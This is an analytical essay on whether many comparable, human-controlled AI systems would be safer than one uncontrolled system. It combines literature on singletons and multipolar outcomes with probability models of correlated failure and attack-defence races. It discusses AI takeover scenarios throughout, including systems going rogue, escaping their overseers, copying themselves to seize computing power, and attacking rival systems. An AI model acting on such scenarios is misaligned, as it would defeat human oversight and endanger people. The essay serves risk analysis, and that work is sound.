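# Would many comparable AI systems under human control be safer than one uncontrolled system?

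## What is being compared

For catastrophic risk, an advanced AI system is one that can plan and carry out long projects at least as well as skilled people can. The danger from such systems may depend on how many there are and whether people can still correct them or switch them off. A common hope is that many systems of roughly equal ability, each under human control, would be safer than a single system under nobody's control. The idea is familiar from politics and business, where rival states and firms check one another and one failure rarely brings everything down. People have debated whether it applies to AI for about twenty years, but much of that debate concerns only half of the comparison.

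### Where the question came from

The debate's first term, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over its domain. Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may never solve among themselves. He also gave an early argument against one. If a state turns bad, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, but a singleton that turns bad has no outsiders to do this.

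His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to machines. A system might keep improving itself until it holds a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The alternative is a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. Progress might stall before any system gets far enough ahead, for instance because of a treaty between governments, though a later shift in power could still produce a singleton. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 17*, say that people might deliberately create a multipolar world for safety. The notes add that forecasting such a world requires knowing how the agents would treat each other, which is unnecessary when forecasting a singleton.

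The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that many systems are more likely than one. A single system can get far ahead only if progress comes in large lumps, and Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* argues that innovation rarely happens that way. He compares the fear that one AI will take over with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry. Most scholars now doubt that unregulated firms would grow so large, he writes, because making something in-house is better than buying it only when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. His argument is mainly a prediction, and it bears on safety only if dividing power among AI systems protects people the way dividing it among firms does.

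In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler considered many AI services instead of many agents. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, most of them built for bounded tasks, with no need for a general agent that rewrites itself. A translation system might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but would use it only to translate. Safety in this picture comes mostly from narrow tasks and from people directing the development work, so it doesn't automatically extend to a group of general-purpose agents. Rohin Shah, one of several critics Hanson quotes, expects a single unified agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once developers can build one. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though language models had turned out very different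 from anything he had anticipated.

Later writers sorted takeover stories by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system takes over or many, what goals the systems pursue, and, where there are many, how alike they are and whether they cooperate. In the classic "brain in a box" story, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world that otherwise looks like today's. In the "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting, and pursue production until they have used up the water and oxygen that people need. Humanity dies in this story even though no single system takes over.

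### Four cases

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that humanity is safer if several superintelligences shape the future (a multipolar outcome) than if only one does (a unipolar outcome). Suppose that each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its aims are compatible with the interests of people in general. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that humanity's ruler will be aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and these will advocate for humanity. People might also keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do. The paper grants that lasting war among the systems, with people as civilian casualties, could reverse its conclusion.

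Nobody controls the systems on either side of that comparison. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AIs that seek power for their own goals, and their models leave out the possibility that people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Their thought experiment therefore varies only the number of systems. The popular question also varies whether humans control them, which gives four cases to distinguish: one system or many, with or without human control.

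| | People can inspect, correct and stop the systems | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant system** | One system, run by a company, a state or a world body | One system pursuing its own aims |
| **Many comparable systems** | Rival systems, each answering to its own operators | Rival systems, each pursuing its own aims |

Most discussions skip the top left cell, perhaps because "single" and "uncontrolled" are so often paired, but a single system can be controlled. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he allows that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents. So a world government that supervised hundreds of AI systems would also be a singleton.

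One uncontrolled system differs from many controlled ones in both number and control, and the effect of adding systems can depend on whether people already have control. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent with one uncontrolled system, 30 per cent with many uncontrolled, 5 per cent with one controlled and 8 per cent with many controlled. Going from one uncontrolled system to many controlled ones therefore cuts the risk by 32 points. If people first gain control of the single system, the risk falls by 35 points, and adding more systems then raises it by 3. If the systems multiply first, the risk falls by 10 points, and gaining control then cuts it by another 22.

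There is reason to expect a pattern like this, because rival systems are most useful when there is a dangerous system to contain. If every system already obeys its operators, adding another mainly adds an operator, who may be careless or belligerent. But the figure of 5 per cent for one controlled system is debatable, because whoever commands that system would have no rival of equal power. Someone who fears a tyrant backed by AI more than an AI accident would set that figure much higher, and might then find that having more systems helps on both routes.

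### Controlled, aligned, rogue

A controlled system is one that people can inspect, correct and stop, whatever its aims. Alignment concerns the aims themselves, so a system can be controlled but not aligned, or the reverse.

A program that schedules warehouse shifts only to maximize parcels per hour, even if that harms the staff, is misaligned. It is still controlled if a manager reads every roster before it takes effect, rejects the cruel ones and can go back to scheduling by hand at any time. An aligned program can also be uncontrolled. For example, a volunteer might write a free flood-warning program that sends accurate warnings and harms nobody. If thousands of strangers copied it onto their own machines, the volunteer would have no way to fix or stop the copies if they began to make errors.

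A rogue system acts against people, and its overseers do not stop it. Neither program does this. The scheduler would go rogue if it found a way to put its rosters into effect over the manager's objection. People can therefore lose control of a system without it being hostile or doing harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an AI "released" once it autonomously pursues its goals. Its designers may release it deliberately or by accident, or it may get out through its own efforts. What happens next depends on its goals. They reason that if a single superintelligence is released and has no rivals, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that it is aligned.

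### What counts as many

Comparable systems are close enough in ability that none can quickly overpower the rest. If the other developers trail the leader by too long, the leader's system may be the only one that matters, even if many others exist. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets a stricter test. It also requires that the systems have different goals, that each hold only part of the power in the world, and that none be able to destroy or control another. These conditions must last for a significant time, though not forever.

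The requirement for different goals matters because of how companies make and run AI. A model is essentially its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model responds. A company can run the same weights on thousands of machines at once. These copies can have different instructions and jobs, but they share any defects that training left in the weights. Training another model from scratch produces different weights and possibly different defects, though there are reasons to expect separately trained models to resemble one another too.

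In the ten per cent thought experiment, about a hundred of a thousand models should turn out aligned if their chances of alignment are independent. If the thousand are copies of one model, and alignment lies in the weights, there is a ten per cent chance that all of them are aligned and a ninety per cent chance that none are. A single system has the same odds, so the law of large numbers, on which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely, does not apply to copies.

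Bostrom's definition of a singleton supports the same conclusion. He would count all sufficiently advanced individuals together as a singleton if they came to accept fundamentally the same values, however many bodies or computers they occupied. A thousand copies of an AI system with one shared aim could therefore count as a single agent as far as the balance of power is concerned.

AI systems can be similar in weights, training, behaviour or aims, so calling them "similar" is of little use without specifying which. Two copies with identical weights may behave differently under different instructions, and two separately trained models may pass the same tests while pursuing different aims. Any of these similarities can cause correlated failure, in which several systems fail together more often than independent systems would. Systems are comparable if they are evenly matched, even if they have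 nothing else in common. The argument from rivalry needs systems that are evenly matched but otherwise different.

### Control assumed and control achieved

"Under human control" can be a premise, meaning that people can inspect, correct and stop every one of the many systems, and do so whenever they should. This rules out a takeover by those systems, because a takeover is a failure of that control. The many controlled systems therefore pose less risk of takeover than any uncontrolled system that has a real chance of being misaligned. But this advantage comes entirely from the premise, so a single controlled system would have it too. The remaining disagreement is about the harm people do with AI systems that obey them.

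Control can also mean something people must achieve for each system and then maintain, with some chance of failing. "Many controlled systems" then describes what the operators intend, and some of the systems may end up uncontrolled. Each additional system is another one that people could lose control of, but it might also help check a system that has escaped control. Which effect is larger depends on probabilities that a simple model can lay out. Many systems may still be safer than one uncontrolled system on this reading, but that doesn't follow from the definition.

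The evidence favours treating human control as something that has to be achieved. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it an open question whether people could build effective means of detecting and disabling dangerous AIs. They think this would take progress on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) or on the shutdown problem (how to build a capable system that lets people switch it off). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that AI agents work with greater autonomy than earlier systems, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

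Having many systems may make human control harder to achieve, for a reason unrelated to accidents. Although Hanson is confident that there will be many systems, he writes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that a design whose values do not drift might solve the problem if there were one main AI. With many systems of similar ability, preventing drift would require strong global governance of all of them, which he thinks would be hard to achieve anytime soon.

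### Which harms count

How the four cases rank depends on what one wants to be safe from. AI takeover has had the most attention, and people often picture it as the work of one machine. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines the danger more broadly, as the permanent and collective disempowerment of nearly all humans, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many." By that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if a group of misaligned systems competed and bargained for centuries without any of them winning, while people had no say in the outcome.

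War and misuse can happen even when every AI system is under human control. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that developers succeed in making AI that follows human orders, and that nobody then stops the technology from spreading. The owners then face a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by attacking although all would do better if none did. They play it only once, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd acknowledges good arguments that events need not go this way. The scenario still matters to the comparison because it involves many controlled systems, and better control over each one would not prevent it.

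*Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier report that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites, describes threats that arise from the interactions of many agents and exceed anything one adversary could manage. Society's resilience to these threats depends on regulation and social norms as much as on securing each component. An inspector who checked each system separately could pass them all and still miss the danger.

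The slowest of the harms is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies and governments hand one decision after another to systems that improve the measured figures, such as reported crime or wealth on paper, until people control very little. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the same international assessment lists threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI. Every system might still have a working off switch, but an operator may be unable to use it without falling too far behind competitors that keep theirs running.

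## A simple model with numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems to one because, even if each has only a ten per cent chance of being aligned, a large population will almost certainly include a few aligned systems. It will also almost certainly include many misaligned ones, and other writers conclude from this that fewer systems are better. Both sides can accept the same probabilities and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe.

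### Good draws and bad draws

The case for a large population rests on what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a critical mass. They argue that humanity may survive even if most systems are misaligned, provided that enough of them are aligned, but they don't say how many would be enough. If each system independently has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned rises from ten per cent for a single system to about 65 per cent for ten systems (1 − 0.9^10) and over 99.99 per cent for a hundred. So if one aligned system could protect everybody, a hundred systems would be very safe even though about ninety of them would be misaligned.

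The opposite argument came up in a debate about how many companies should build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considered merging all Western work on AGI into one project, and tentatively concluded that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. Aaron Scher replied that the note had missed an important argument. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and a single bad draw could be catastrophic.

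If each draw is bad with chance q, then N independent draws are all good with chance (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one bad draw is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Scher gives a five per cent risk of misalignment as an example of a gamble to take as few times as possible. At this risk, ten draws include at least one bad draw 40 per cent of the time, and twenty draws do so 64 per cent of the time.

This argument assumes that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. Scher believes that if attackers and defenders had similar resources, humanity would lose, so having an aligned system three months before someone else builds a misaligned one wouldn't help much. Others in the debate suggested that one responsible project might save everyone, for instance by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it. Scher grants that "one good apple saves the bunch" is plausible, but thinks it unlikely unless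 AGI development is centralized.

### One model for both arguments

A simple model can represent both positions. It has N equally powerful systems, each with the same probability q of going rogue. If at least k of them go rogue, there is a catastrophe that the others cannot prevent. The tipping number k depends mainly on how well the remaining systems can defend people.

In the urn argument k is 1, since one bad system is enough to cause catastrophe. If one good system is enough to save everybody, k equals N, because catastrophe then requires every system to go rogue. If safety takes a critical mass of good systems, k is between 1 and N. For example, if humanity needs at least three aligned systems out of ten, it is lost once eight have gone rogue, so k is 8. To apply the model to the thought experiment, we have to assume that every misaligned system goes rogue and no aligned one does. That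 is a fair simplification when nobody controls the systems, and it makes q equal to 0.9. When people have some control, they may stop a misaligned system from going rogue, so q can be much lower than the chance of misalignment.

The model also needs a measure of how much the systems tend to fail together. Let r be the correlation between any two systems in whether they go rogue, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always do the same). The simplest way to include this is to assume two cases. With chance r, a single draw decides for all the systems, so either all go rogue, with chance q, or none does. With chance 1 − r, each system goes rogue independently with chance q.

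In the shared case, catastrophe has chance q, because if all N systems go rogue, the number is bound to reach k. In the separate case, catastrophe has whatever chance there is that k or more of N independent systems go rogue, which the standard binomial formula gives. Weighting each case by how likely it is gives M, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI systems going rogue:

M = r·q + (1 − r)·P(at least k of N are rogue, if independent)

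The distribution behind this formula comes from the statistician Alberto Luceño. In *Bayesian analysis of a correlated binomial model*, Diniz, Tutia and Leite (2010) prove that mixing the two cases in this way gives every pair the same correlation, r. The chance that two systems both go rogue is r·q + (1 − r)·q², whereas it would be q² if they were independent. Dividing the difference, r·q(1 − q), by the variance of a single system's outcome, q(1 − q), gives the correlation, r.

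Diniz and colleagues applied the model to soybean seedlings, which compete for nutrients when they share a pot. Researchers grew six seedlings in each of twenty pots and selected the best plants. They selected all six in three of the pots. A model that treated the seedlings as independent predicted about one such pot, and the correlated model, with an estimated correlation of about 0.13, predicted about two. Even a weak correlation can make extreme outcomes noticeably more common, including a catastrophe when k is large.

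Engineers who design safety systems face the same problem. A power station may have several backup pumps, but they give little protection if one flood disables them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that failures with a shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading work on this since the 1970s. The beta-factor model, one of the methods they list, treats a fixed fraction of each component's failures as failures of every component at once, much as the r·q term does for AI systems.

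### Ten systems

Suppose there are ten systems and it takes a majority, six, to cause a catastrophe. Each has a 0.1 chance of going rogue. If they are independent, the chance that six or more go rogue is only 0.00015. If r is 0.5, the chance is half of 0.00015 plus half of 0.1, the risk in the shared case, or about 0.050. The next table gives M for this case and two others. The values of q, k and r are illustrative.

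| Chance that each system is rogue (q) | Rogue systems needed (k) | M if r = 0 | M if r = 0.5 | M if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the last column, M always equals q, because ten systems that all go rogue together or not at all carry the same risk as one, whatever the tipping number. Copies of one model might behave almost this way.

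Correlation has opposite effects in the first two rows, even though the average number of rogue systems is always one (ten systems times a q of 0.1). If the systems are independent, the rogue ones mostly appear one or two at a time. If the systems are fully correlated, usually none go rogue, but one time in ten all ten do. Independence is much safer when catastrophe takes six rogue systems, because six independent systems almost never go rogue together. When one is enough, independence is worse, because at least one system goes rogue much more often.

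In the third row, the systems are very likely to go rogue, so preventing catastrophe depends on getting five good ones by luck. Ten independent draws are less likely to do this than a single shared draw, because they will probably produce only about one good system.

As a rough rule, differences between systems help when q is well below k/N and hurt when q is above it. For ten systems and a tipping number of six, the break-even q is about 0.58, close to the k/N of 0.6. For small tipping numbers, the break-even q is much lower than k/N. If two rogue systems are enough, independence helps only when q is below about 0.025, although k/N is 0.2. If one is enough, independence never helps.

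A small change in the tipping number can reverse the comparison. With q at 0.1, a single system has a 0.10 chance of catastrophe. Ten independent systems have a 0.26 chance if two rogue systems are enough to cause one, and a 0.07 chance if it takes three. The ten are therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks that two rogue systems could not overpower the other eight.

The result of the original thought experiment depends just as much on how many aligned systems are needed to protect humanity. There, q is 0.9, so a single system has a 0.9 chance of causing catastrophe. With ten independent systems, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.35 if one aligned system is enough. If two are needed, the chance is 0.74, and if three are needed, it is 0.93, which is worse than with a single system. With a hundred independent systems, the population is safer than a single system as long as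 fourteen aligned ones are enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein can therefore be right even if most systems are misaligned, but only if a small minority of aligned systems can protect people from the rest.

Correlation weakens their case further. If r is 0.5, the systems are all aligned or misaligned together half the time, and in nine of ten such cases they are all misaligned. That alone puts the risk at 0.45, even if there are a million systems and a single aligned one would be enough. In general, M can't fall below r·q, because adding systems doesn't prevent a failure that affects all of them. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.5, this floor is 0.05, and ten systems with a tipping number of six are already very close to it. Reducing the risk further requires making the systems safer or less alike.

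Adding systems can also raise the risk if the tipping number doesn't rise with them. Suppose the number of independent systems grows from ten to a hundred, each still with a 0.1 chance of going rogue. If it now takes sixty rogue systems to cause a catastrophe, the risk is practically zero. But if six can still do it, the risk rises from 0.00015 to 0.94, because on average ten will go rogue. A fixed tipping number would make sense if a few rogue systems could release a pathogen that kills most people, however many good systems there were. It would make less sense for a contest over territory or computing power, where extra defenders add to the strength that attackers have to overcome.

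Correlation also limits the risk in the urn argument. If one rogue system is enough and the systems are independent, M approaches certainty as their number grows. With r at 0.5 and q at 0.1, M can't rise above 0.55, because half the time all the systems share a single draw. Developers who think that any rogue system would be fatal might therefore prefer copying one well-tested model to building ten different ones. But they would need to be sure that one rogue system is enough, because if the tipping number were higher, copying would lose most of the protection that ten different systems could offer.

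### Harm by the owners

M covers only catastrophes caused by rogue systems. The owners of obedient systems might also start a war, seize power or let a dangerous weapon spread. Let h be the chance that they cause a disaster on the same scale. If this risk is independent of M, people escape both with chance (1 − M)(1 − h), so the total is:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − M)(1 − h)

With ten systems, q at 0.1, r at 0.5 and h at 0.2, the total is 0.24 if the tipping number is six and 0.50 if it is one. In the first case most of the danger comes from the owners, so even if alignment research removed every chance of a system going rogue, the total would fall only from 0.24 to 0.20. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues, without numbers, that solving alignment and applying the solution to every leading AI system would remove only one of several risks.

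An h of 0.2 covers all ten owners together, so the chance for each can be much lower. If any one of them could cause the disaster, and their chances were independent, a 2.2 per cent chance for each would be enough. This figure again comes from the urn formula, applied to people instead of machines.

However, the two risks may not be independent. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they may even be negatively correlated, because learning that a takeover by misaligned AI isn't realistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. An owner who trusts AI systems to obey may be more willing to arm them. The risks could also be positively correlated, for example if careless governments both supervised AI badly and started wars.

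However the two risks are related, the total is at least the larger of them and at most their sum. For a tipping number of six, the total is between 0.20 and 0.25, so the assumption of independence hardly matters. The assumption matters more for a tipping number of one, where the range is 0.38 to 0.58.

### How much of the gain comes from control

The popular comparison is between many controlled systems and one uncontrolled system. In the next table, an uncontrolled system goes rogue with chance 0.9 and a controlled one with chance 0.1, so "controlled" means that people have set up control and it usually works. The correlation is 0.5 wherever there are ten systems. Uncontrolled systems have no owner in command, so h doesn't apply to them. For controlled systems, h is 0.2, whether there is one owner or ten.

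| Case | M | h | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uncontrolled system | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| Ten uncontrolled systems (k = 6 or k = 1) | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |
| One controlled system | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Ten controlled systems (k = 6) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Ten controlled systems (k = 1) | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Going from one uncontrolled system to ten controlled ones with a tipping number of six cuts the risk by 66 points, from 0.90 to 0.24. Controlling the single system cuts it by 62 points, and adding nine more controlled systems cuts it by only another 4. With a tipping number of one, the risk from ten controlled systems is still 40 points lower than from the uncontrolled one, but 22 points higher than from one controlled system. A reader who compared only the first and last rows could attribute the improvement to the number of systems, when it came entirely from control.

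Most of that improvement comes from assuming that q is 0.1 for controlled systems and 0.9 for uncontrolled ones. If control worked less well and q were 0.5, one controlled system would have a total risk of 0.60. Ten would have a total risk of 0.55 with a tipping number of six and 0.80 with a tipping number of one. If we assume control never fails, q and M are both zero. The total risk is then h, and the number of systems matters only through its effect on the owners.

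This makes the choice of h for a single owner important. The table uses the same value as for ten rival owners. The true value could be higher, because an owner with no rivals to fear might become a tyrant, or lower, because that owner would have nobody of equal strength to fight. Ten controlled systems are safer than one if the single owner's h is above about 0.16 with a tipping number of six, or above about 0.45 with a tipping number of one. A reader who puts the chance of AI-backed tyranny at a half would therefore choose the ten systems in either case, even though they would be more likely to produce a rogue.

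### What the model leaves out

The 0.9 comes from the thought experiment and the other inputs are invented. None of them is a forecast. Published estimates of one quantity are also easy to mistake for estimates of another. For example, the forum version of the Forethought note *Should there be just one western AGI project* puts the chance of doom from misalignment below ten per cent. That is an estimate of something like M for the world as a whole. Someone who expected other systems to contain the rogue ones could give the same estimate and still put q much higher.

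The correlation r is also a simplification, because two populations can have the same correlation between pairs but different chances of k failures. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes the beta-binomial model, in which all the systems share a failure probability that itself varies. The systems may all be fairly safe or all fairly dangerous, but once that probability is set, each fails independently. For ten systems with q at 0.1 and r at 0.5, this model gives an M of 0.07 instead of 0.05 when the tipping number is six, and 0.26 instead of 0.38 when it is one. Ten systems are still safer than a single system at 0.10 in the first case and more dangerous in the second, but both differences are considerably smaller.

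Neither version of r can be negative, as *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) points out for the all-or-separate model. But failures could conceivably be negatively correlated, if one developer's failure frightened the others into fixing their own systems in time. Several failures at once would then be even rarer than if failures were independent.

The model leaves out time. M is the chance of catastrophe over some unstated period, as if all the systems were built once and then either went rogue or didn't. If 0.05 were the risk in each year, and the years were independent, the risk over a decade would be 0.40. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that people might prevent misuse for a while and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people involved change.

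Scher expects the pace of invention to make this worse. He thinks superintelligent systems might produce a century of technological progress in about five years, including many lethal inventions. Aligned systems would have to find a defence against each one in time. The tipping number, k, could then be six for one weapon and one for the next, so a single value would not show when the danger is greatest.

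Another simplification is that every system counts equally. Suppose one of the ten runs on most of the world's computing power and could cause a catastrophe alone. Then M is at least 0.1, the chance that this system goes rogue, even if the other nine are perfectly safe, so the ten would offer no more protection than one system.

The model also counts only complete catastrophes. People who kept some influence as junior partners of powerful AI systems would be worse off than people in full control and far better off than the dead, but the model has to classify their situation as either a catastrophe or not. The gradual loss of human influence doesn't fit the model well either, because it could happen without any system going rogue or any owner intending harm.

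Perhaps the model's most serious limitation is that it keeps q and h fixed when the number of systems, N, changes. Forethought suggests that rivalry between projects could make them neglect safety, which would raise q as N grows. But rivals might also examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, which would lower q. A merger would also change h, because it would remove competitors who might expose a project's abuses.

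Scher gives a numerical example in which the risk of theft falls for each project but rises overall. Suppose that hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single central project. With three projects, they might have to divide their efforts, leaving a 33 per cent chance of success against each. The chance that they steal at least one model is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance for each fell to about 21 per cent. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* likewise argues that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. The tipping number for theft is therefore one, although a single stolen model would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

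Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a similar problem with their own preference for many systems. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AI at all, and harder to detect and disable it. Greater variety among AI systems should lower r, but they add that it could also make the systems harder to align by a single method, which would raise q. Variety could still reduce the overall risk. If ten identical systems each have a q of 0.1 and it takes six to cause a catastrophe, making them fully independent reduces the risk as long as q stays below about 0.35. If one rogue system is enough, q would have to fall to about 0.01 for independence to leave the risk unchanged.

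## Whether the others could stop a rogue system

People who see safety in numbers expect that many systems would have to go rogue before the rest could no longer contain them. They hope that if one of ten equally able systems turned on humanity, the other nine would stop it. For that to work, somebody has to notice the rogue system, and the others have to find a countermeasure and put it in place in time. Whether they would want to help is a separate question.

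### Strength in numbers

If attacking and defending are about equally easy for AI systems, a population of mostly well-behaved ones might withstand a few rogues, as human societies do. Every large society includes some violent and dishonest people, but few of them do lasting damage to the society as a whole, because everyone else outnumbers them, holds most of the money and weapons, and pays a police force to look for them.

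Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar argument about states. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out that North Korea has more than fifty nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world with its present weapons two hundred years ago. Today it is poor and isolated, because other states are much stronger. He concludes that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

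Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. Governments already keep order by spending far more on defence and policing than criminals, terrorists and hostile states spend on attacks. He expects this to keep working after superintelligence arrives if the defenders keep a large enough lead. Intelligence might help attackers more than defenders, but he argues that the difference is finite, so a high enough ratio of defenders to attackers would still be safe.

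The ratio of controlled to rogue systems matters a great deal. In the discussion under *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Barak says he means an advantage similar to the United States' dominance over North Korea, not its near parity with Russia in nuclear weapons. If one of ten equal systems goes rogue, the others outnumber it nine to one, but if four go rogue and act together, the others outnumber them only six to four.

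The odds can also change during the conflict. One objection to Barak is that AI systems differ from a human population because the most powerful one can copy itself until it occupies most of the available computing power. A gifted criminal is still one person, but a rogue system that started with a tenth of the world's computing power and seized half of what the others had would end up with 55 per cent. Whether the other nine systems can contain it therefore depends on how fast each side can act.

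### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the race between attack and defence to estimate whether one AI system or several will survive. The first system to become powerful has a reason to disable any rival that might later obstruct its plans, so the second has a reason to protect itself. By their definition, an attack permanently disempowers a rival unless that rival has completed a defence.

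The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time (TT) runs from when a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

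If the clock starts with the first system's takeoff, its attack is ready at TT + AT. The second system's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first system wins if its attack comes earlier:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or AT < LT + DT

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff takes the same time for both systems, so a slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally and doesn't change which comes first. Bostrom had argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. If progress is slow for nine months and then very fast, the leader becomes a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the fast phase. That lead makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because a completed defence stops an attacker of any strength, but it would matter a great deal if a much stronger attacker could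 break through.

The inequality favours the attacker. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses, because it started later. To survive, it must prepare its defence in less time than the attacker takes to prepare its attack, by a margin larger than the lag. Two systems are therefore comparable, in this sense, if the lag plus the defence time is no longer than either one's attack time.

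Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases, treating each time as normally distributed to allow for uncertainty. In the first, the lag averages 60 units, say days, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3. The second system would be ready 57 days too late on average, so a single winner is practically certain. In the other case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, so the second system is ready 12 days early on average. The standard deviations are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack time and 1 for the defence time, which combine to about 4.4 if the times are independent. The attacker wins only if the difference from the average favours it by more than 12 days, which has a probability of about 0.003.

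The next table adds three longer lags to the second case and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | almost 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 21 | 30 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 27 | 30 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 30 | 3 | 0.92 |

With eighteen more days of lag, the situation goes from nearly safe to nearly hopeless. The change is this abrupt because the example assumes we know the times quite precisely. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days instead of 3, the 0.003 would rise to about 0.22. The 0.003 is therefore not very reassuring if we have little idea how long an attack would take.

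The model can also be used without exact times. The first system wins if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with defences taking about half as long as attacks. They give that person a probability of at least 0.92 that a single system wins, almost all of which comes from the lag.

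### What happens without the assumptions

The basic model has eight simplifying assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four in the table below and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The first system always attacks and the second always defends | A system attacks only if it expects to gain by it, so a heavy penalty for failure can deter it |
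| The leader can't defend and the laggard can't attack | Little: the laggard's attack works only if lag plus attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time |
| Each system knows which is ahead | Both lean towards defence, since either might be the one that is behind |
| There are only two systems | A single winner has to defeat every rival, so attacking is less attractive |
| Attacks either surely succeed or surely fail | Relative strength matters, and so does the shape of the takeoff |
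| There is one round of action | Unknown: they leave repeated conflict to later work |
| Neither system knows what the other has decided | A laggard that learns of a planned attack can prepare for it, and the leader has to allow for this |
| The systems can't bargain | Large gains from trade could persuade the leader to leave its rivals alone |

The penalty for failure may be the easiest of these for people to influence. Suppose, using invented values, that a system values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 40 and a failed attack at 30. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.14. If the other systems would punish a failed attack harshly enough to lower its value to −200, the chance would have to exceed 0.8. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest economic sanctions or retaliation as possible penalties. Without a substantial penalty, they expect the leading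 system to attack almost every time.

Extra rivals make a rogue system easier to stop because it has to divide its resources among them and succeed in every attack. If it had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals, and the results were independent, it would defeat them all only 39 per cent of the time. If all nine ran software with the same flaw, however, one method of attack might work on all of them, and the chance of defeating them all would rise to about 90 per cent.

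Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention that building an aligned system may involve extra constraints that make it slower or less capable, which would hurt the defenders. Researchers call this an alignment tax. The two takeoff times would then no longer cancel out, and a misaligned leader's head start would be the lag plus any extra time its aligned rival needed to develop.

The model's most important limitation for human safety is that an AI system's defence need only protect the system itself. It need not protect hospitals, power stations or anyone's life, so several AI systems could survive a conflict that people did not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that an attack on humanity would look more like conventional war, and that the model is not a natural description of such an attack. Containing a rogue system also means defending people, which probably takes longer than defending a data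 centre.

### More effort on both sides

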